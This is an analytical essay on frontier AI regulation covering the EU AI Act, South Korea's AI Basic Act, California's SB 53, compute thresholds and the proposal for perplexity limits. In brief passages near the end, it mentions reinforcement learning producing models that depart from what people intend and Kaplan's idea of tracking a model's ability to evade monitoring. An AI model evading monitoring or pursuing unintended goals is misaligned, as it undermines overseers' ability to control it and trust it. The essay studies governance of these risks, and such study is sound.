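In 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung forecast that parts of the EU's AI Act would spread abroad. They expected Brussels to have a bigger effect than Washington or Beijing, partly because they thought the United States was unlikely to pass stricter rules than the EU. They also briefly mentioned a possible "California effect", in which California's AI rules could influence federal ones.

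South Korea's AI Basic Act is the clearest case of a national law that resembles the EU's. The act and its implementing decree took effect on 22 January 2026. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) places it "in the footsteps" of the EU's AI Act and of Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI. Its "high-impact" category, which covers AI used in fields such as health care and hiring, is similar to the EU's "high-risk" category. Operators of high-impact systems must have a risk management plan, provide a way for people to intervene, protect users and keep records of what they have done. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) notes that they must also make efforts to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights.

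The Korean act is much milder than the EU's. Its maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, while a company that breaches the EU's high-risk duties can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. The Korean ministry also treats a company as compliant if it already meets similar duties under another law, such as the one on digital medical products, so the maker of the X-ray program would not need a second set of paperwork in Korea. 양 (2025), in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, an article on the act and social security, describes the act as a mixture of a European model that stresses fundamental rights and an American one that promotes industry, with more weight on promotion. The compute threshold fits this description, since it is the American number in a law with a partly European structure.

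Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that Korean officials also presented the act's safety duties for frontier models as a legislative first. The EU's duties for models with systemic risk had applied since August 2025, so the claim depends on not counting the EU as a country.

Vietnam passed an AI law in December 2025 that sorts systems by risk, while Japan's AI law of May 2025 promotes research and use and has no fines. A Canadian bill on "high-impact" systems lapsed in January 2025. The forecast that other countries would adopt some EU-inspired rules was correct, but so far far fewer countries have imitated the AI Act than the EU's data protection law.

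Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast has been less accurate for frontier models. American states used California's text, California's legislature took its compute threshold from a federal order, and South Korea preferred that threshold to the EU's. Federal law remained weaker than the EU's, as they expected, but California supplied the template in this area. If Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, it would be a good example of the California effect they mentioned.

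They had also suggested that EU rules might change how companies build and document general-purpose models everywhere. This is hard to check, because a safety framework that a company publishes today may be a response to EU rules, to California's or to neither. The largest developers now publish such frameworks worldwide, as one would expect from the EU's approach, but according to SB 53's findings they were already doing so voluntarily.

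### The postponement

Siegmann and Anderljung thought a worldwide effect on products was particularly likely for high-risk systems such as medical devices. Their prediction cannot be tested yet, because the EU has postponed the duties on these systems. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date from August 2026 to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, the National Law Review reported that month. The later date is for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

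South Korea did not follow the EU in delaying its duties for high-impact AI, which had already started in January, before the EU's original date. In May 2026, the ministry proposed changes to the decree. The Asia Business Daily's *Amendment to AI Framework Act Enforcement Decree Prepared* describes several, including a wider list of groups vulnerable where AI is concerned, such as farm workers. None of the changes it describes delays the duties.

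The Korean government chose a different kind of relief. It will not fine companies for at least the first year, although their duties still apply. The ministry announced this on 12 November 2025, a week before the European Commission formally proposed its own delay, so it was not copying that proposal. Colorado's legislature had acted even earlier, voting in August 2025 to postpone the start of the state's high-risk law from February to June 2026.

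Suppose a developer sells software in Seoul and Paris that ranks job applicants. Since January 2026, Korean law has required the software to include a way for people to intervene, but the AI Act will not require one until December 2027. If the developer sells the same version in both cities, its French customers will get that protection early because of a Korean law that the EU's act influenced.

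## Whether frontier AI rules are being fixed too early

When American officials set a compute threshold of 10^26 operations in October 2023, they had little evidence about which models would turn out to be dangerous. California, New York, Illinois and South Korea have since adopted the same number. Even if researchers now found a test of finished models that identified the dangerous ones much better, California might well keep its threshold, because switching alone would leave developers with two different lists of covered models to follow. Each jurisdiction that copies a definition, threshold or reporting format makes it harder to correct, much as each new adopter of a technology makes it harder to replace in Arthur's model of lock-in.

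Waiting would help only if lawmakers learned enough to choose better and could still control the technology by then. David Collingridge doubted that both conditions would usually hold. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that a society can easily change a technology while it is new but cannot foresee its harms. By the time the harms are clear, companies and users have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his cases was leaded gasoline, which refiners and engine makers had come to depend on before its health risks became a public issue. He recommended choosing options that are easy to correct if they prove wrong.

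The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between computing power and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so lawmakers should not rely on it heavily. Governor Newsom made a similar point that year when he vetoed California's SB 1047, warning that small, specialized models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

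On the other side, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it is urgent to slow AI development now because safeguards, security and society's preparations are all inadequate. They write for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. They would accept a flawed first standard and amend it over time.

### How far the comparison with medical devices holds

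Medical device regulation provides the best available evidence on how early rules age, but frontier AI differs from devices in several ways that affect lock-in.

| | Medical devices | Frontier AI | Effect on lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared texts | Voluntary documents | Statutes, copied from one another | Stronger |
| Companies covered | Thousands | A handful | Weaker |
| Main duty | Approval before sale | Publishing frameworks and reporting incidents | Weaker |
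| Pace of change | Often years between versions | Months between models | Rules go out of date sooner |

The IMDRF's N12 risk grid has lasted since 2014 even though it is voluntary, and statutes such as the EU's Rule 11 on software are even harder to change. New York rewrote its frontier AI law within months, but before any company had to comply.

The small number of frontier AI developers makes the rules easier to correct. Thousands of device makers have built their files and staff training around existing rules, while a few AI companies could rewrite their safety frameworks fairly quickly and agree among themselves on a new measure. But each AI company has far more influence on the rules than a typical device maker. SB 53 largely requires what the big developers were already doing, so copying it in other states also spreads those developers' practices.

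A mistake in a disclosure law usually does less damage than a mistake in an approval rule. If a device rule is too strict, patients wait for a useful product, but a disclosure rule that is too broad mostly creates unnecessary paperwork. The reports may also help lawmakers write a better rule, which waiting would not do. The danger is a disclosure rule that covers too little. If a regulator puts the X-ray program in too low a category, its maker still has duties under device law, but a developer whose models all stay below 10^26 operations has no duties as a frontier developer in California.

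Frontier AI changes monthly, which makes it riskier both to fix rules early and to wait. A threshold chosen for the models of 2023 now applies to models several generations later, so it needs more frequent revision than a medical device rule does. But a legislature that waited for the technology to settle might wait indefinitely. It would also learn little about the events that frontier laws are meant to prevent, because catastrophes with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries are rare. Medical device regulators, by contrast, learn from a steady stream of adverse event reports.

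### How a compute threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. If training becomes *g* times as efficient each year, a capability that took 10^26 operations at the start takes

10^26 / *g*^*t*

after *t* years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an estimate of 3 for *g*. After three years the result is 10^26 / 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24.

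More recent work points to a faster rate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined estimates of models' capabilities with their training compute and release dates, and found a central estimate of about 6 a year. For models with the most efficient algorithms, the rate was about 9, with estimates from 3 to 40. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6, from a 2024 study.

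| Efficiency gain per year | Operations needed after three years | Time until 10^25 operations are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.3 years |
| 9 times | 1.4 × 10^23 | 1.0 years |

At the central rate of 6, a developer in late 2026 could match a 10^26 model from late 2023 with a training run only about one and a half times as large as GPT-3's in 2020. That run would also be far below the EU's threshold of 10^25.

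The calculation assumes that efficiency improves at the same rate every year and for training runs of every size, and neither assumption is quite true. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 percent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to a single change, the switch from an older network design called the LSTM to the transformer. It also finds much smaller gains in small training runs. For runs of 10^16 operations, the gain over a decade might be only 20-fold, compared with an earlier overall estimate of 22,000-fold. Commercial models use far more operations than that, but the result is a reason not to read the table as a forecast.

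Training efficiency is also different from the price of using a model. Prices have fallen partly because chips have become cheaper and because companies run their finished models more efficiently. A compute threshold counts only the operations used in training, so a price cut does not change whether a model crosses it. Cheaper chips do, however, let more companies afford a run of 10^26 operations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* estimates that operations per dollar increase by a factor of about 1.3 each year. On that estimate, a run that costs $300 million today would cost about $140 million in three years, which slowly weakens California's argument that the threshold affects only companies with huge training budgets.

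Some of the most capable models may already fall below the compute threshold. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set performance records, had used less than 10^26 operations. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that this count includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks for rewards. A reply to the post pointed out that, because Anthropic said only "most", the largest Claude models may have used more. California requires a report only for new frontier models, so Anthropic may have had no legal duty there to publish one for some of its strongest releases, though it does publish such reports voluntarily.

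Meanwhile, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that compute for the most compute-intensive models has risen about fivefold a year and that the biggest runs have probably passed 10^26. A threshold can therefore become outdated in two opposite directions. To keep covering only the largest runs of the day, lawmakers would have to multiply a 10^26 threshold by 5 each year, which would bring it to 1.25 × 10^28 after three years. To keep covering the same level of ability, they would have to divide it by 6 each year, which would bring it to 4.6 × 10^23 over the same period, 27,000 times lower.

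The EU describes systemic risk in terms of the most advanced models, which suggests raising the threshold, while California's law is about deaths and property damage, which suggests lowering it. Jurisdictions that copied the same threshold for different purposes may therefore disagree about whether to raise or lower it.

#### Answers to the aging problem

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that regulators should use compute as an initial filter for models that deserve a closer look, and should not use it alone to decide what a developer must do. This answers the complaint that thresholds cover harmless models, since regulators can exempt those after reviewing them, but the filter would still miss dangerous models below the threshold. Lawmakers could catch more of these by lowering the threshold, say to 10^24 operations, but many more developers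 would then have to go through testing. The EU comes closest to Heim and Koessler's design, since a provider whose model exceeds 10^25 can argue that it exceptionally does not pose systemic risk.

California, New York and Illinois add a revenue test, which does not become outdated as algorithms improve. But it only determines which frontier developers have the heavier duties, so it can't make up for an outdated compute threshold. A company with $10 billion in revenue and no model above 10^26 operations is outside all three laws. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating companies, such as those that spend very large sums on AI research, instead of individual models. An efficient new model from a big developer would then be covered automatically, but one from a small developer might not be.

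In the EU, regulators can also designate a model below the threshold, either on their own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. But somebody has to notice the model first, and its developer may have released a successor by the time officials have examined it.

### Perplexity as a replacement

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a measure that takes algorithmic progress into account. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported that Jakub Pachocki wanted AI companies to share a metric called perplexity. He proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

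A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, expanded on the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI can exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that they did not propose a first limit, anyone to check compliance or a penalty for breaking the rules.

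Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Developers measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from large amounts of text. For a test text of *N* tokens (words or pieces of words), where the model gave the token that actually came next a probability *p*, the loss is the average of −ln *p* over all *N* tokens, and

perplexity = *e*^loss.

Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The loss is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, so the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice between four equally likely tokens. Lower values are better for both measures.

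A compute threshold becomes outdated as developers find more efficient ways to pretrain models, because the same number of operations then produces a lower perplexity. A limit on perplexity would not become outdated in this way. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commenter from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, who considered perplexity a much better basis than compute for this reason. However, a perplexity limit would be harder to apply, because developers can only forecast a model's perplexity before training.

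A perplexity limit would also need revision, and it is hard to know how often. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed test set from OpenAI's own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. If companies had set a limit 0.1 below the best model's loss, models would have reached it in about four and a half years at the old rate but in less than eight months at the new one. The researcher Toby Ord suggested that some of the acceleration could be a measurement artifact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. According to Radar Digital, the measured abilities of finished models have not accelerated to the same extent.

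#### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but listed three drawbacks to using it as a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) describes these drawbacks in detail.

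Perplexity misses what models learn after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149, so a perplexity limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Among Anthropic's own models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. These comparisons are imperfect, because the two companies measure loss on different data and Anthropic tested the models under varying settings. But the differences in score between models with the same loss are large. OpenAI's proposal did allow for other measurements alongside perplexity.

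Kaplan also argued that developers could easily game the number by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produces the letter Z gives zero probability to any token containing one, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite even though it could be very capable. Auditors would spot this trick, but they might struggle to judge whether a subtler change counts as cheating.

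Even honest developers can report different perplexities for equally good predictions, because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a text into 250 tokens with an average loss of 1.0, and another splits the same text into 200 tokens with an average loss of 1.25. Both have a total loss of 250, so they predicted the text equally well. But their perplexities are about 2.7 and 3.5, so a rule against perplexities below 3 would stop only the first. Measuring loss per character would solve this problem, but companies would also have to agree on the test data and keep it out of their training sets.

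Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) summarizes Anthropic's reply and notes that companies would also have an incentive to save up pretraining improvements while the limit held.

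Larsen and colleagues call these unused improvements an "overhang". If a limit holds for a year while training methods become six times as efficient, each company can use the whole year's progress in its next model once the companies lift the limit. Larsen and colleagues still support the limit because they think the extra time is probably worth more than the later jump, and companies might lift the limit gradually. They would like it much better if it also restricted research on pretraining methods.

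Besides loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what people worry about but harder to turn into a single number that a law could use. Lorica similarly argues that AI's share of development work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as performance.

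Both companies would be bound by the limits they agree on, so neither is a neutral judge of the best measure. They disagree partly because they differ on how hard a first standard would be to amend. Larsen and colleagues expect companies to notice serious gaming and improve the rule, and think an existing standard would make it easier to add limits on other kinds of training. They acknowledge that a first standard could crowd out better measures but consider this the smaller risk. Their view seems plausible while a few companies are agreeing on a voluntary standard. It would be less plausible if several legislatures wrote the same perplexity figure into law, because each would also have to adopt the test data behind it, and somebody would have to replace the data whenever it leaked.

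### Provisions for later correction

The existing laws differ mainly in who can change a threshold and in what happens if nobody acts.

| Provision | Who can change the threshold | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object | It stays |
| California's SB 53 | The legislature, after yearly advice from a state department | It stays |
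| South Korea's decree | The government | It stays |
| US executive order, 2023 | The secretary of commerce | It stays, but a new president revoked the order |
| Sunset clause | The legislature | The rule expires |

The EU has the most developed procedure for updating its threshold. Article 51 of the AI Act lets the Commission amend the 10^25 threshold and add benchmarks when technical progress, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware, requires it. Parliament and the member states have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, the operations needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of about 1.6 in three months and 2.4 in six. By comparison, the EU took about eight months to postpone the duties on high-risk systems through ordinary legislation, although the matter was urgent. The Commission does not appear to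 have used its power to amend the threshold so far.

In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes. Only the legislature can make those changes. SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the threshold by regulation.

SB 53 also directs the department to prefer a simple definition that outsiders can verify and that lets developers determine early, ideally before training, whether the law covers them. These criteria are sensible, but they favor compute over perplexity or tests of finished models. The department must also consider thresholds used in federal law and international standards, so the review could bring California's definition closer to those used elsewhere without making it more accurate.

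South Korea put its threshold in an enforcement decree, which the government can amend without a new act of parliament. The ministry proposed changes to other parts of the decree in May 2026, four months after it took effect, so this route is evidently quick. Under the American order of 2023, the Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule in September 2024 that kept the 10^26 threshold for models but raised the networking speed that defined a large computing cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. President Trump revoked the order before the rule became final.

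A sunset clause makes a rule expire on a set date unless the legislature votes to keep it. SB 53 has no such clause. The FDA's authority to charge device manufacturers for reviewing their products works in a similar way. It expires every five years, and Congress has renewed it each time since 2002, often amending other parts of device law in the same bill. Five years would be a long interval for frontier AI, but a shorter one would risk a divided legislature letting a useful rule lapse.

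Lawmakers can also keep technical details in an annex that officials update separately from the main law. The AI Act does this for the documentation that providers of general-purpose models must prepare, and the Commission can amend those annexes as technology develops. Such updates can be frequent. The IMDRF, for example, revises its adverse event codes every year. A perplexity limit would fit well in such an annex because officials could publish each version of the test data with its limit.

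The United States has revised a computing threshold many times before. In the 1990s it restricted exports of computers above a certain speed. As ordinary computers became faster, the government raised the limit for countries such as China and India from a few billion theoretical operations per second in the mid-1990s to 190 billion in 2002. Congress required a waiting period before each increase, initially 180 days and later shorter. In 2006 the government replaced the unit of measurement.

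Computer makers wanted every one of those increases. To keep covering AI models of the same ability, a threshold would have to go down. That would bring more companies under the law, and few companies would lobby for it. Another of the Commission's compute figures fits this pattern. In spring 2025 the Commission consulted on treating 10^22 operations as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose, and that summer it settled on 10^23, which covers fewer developers.
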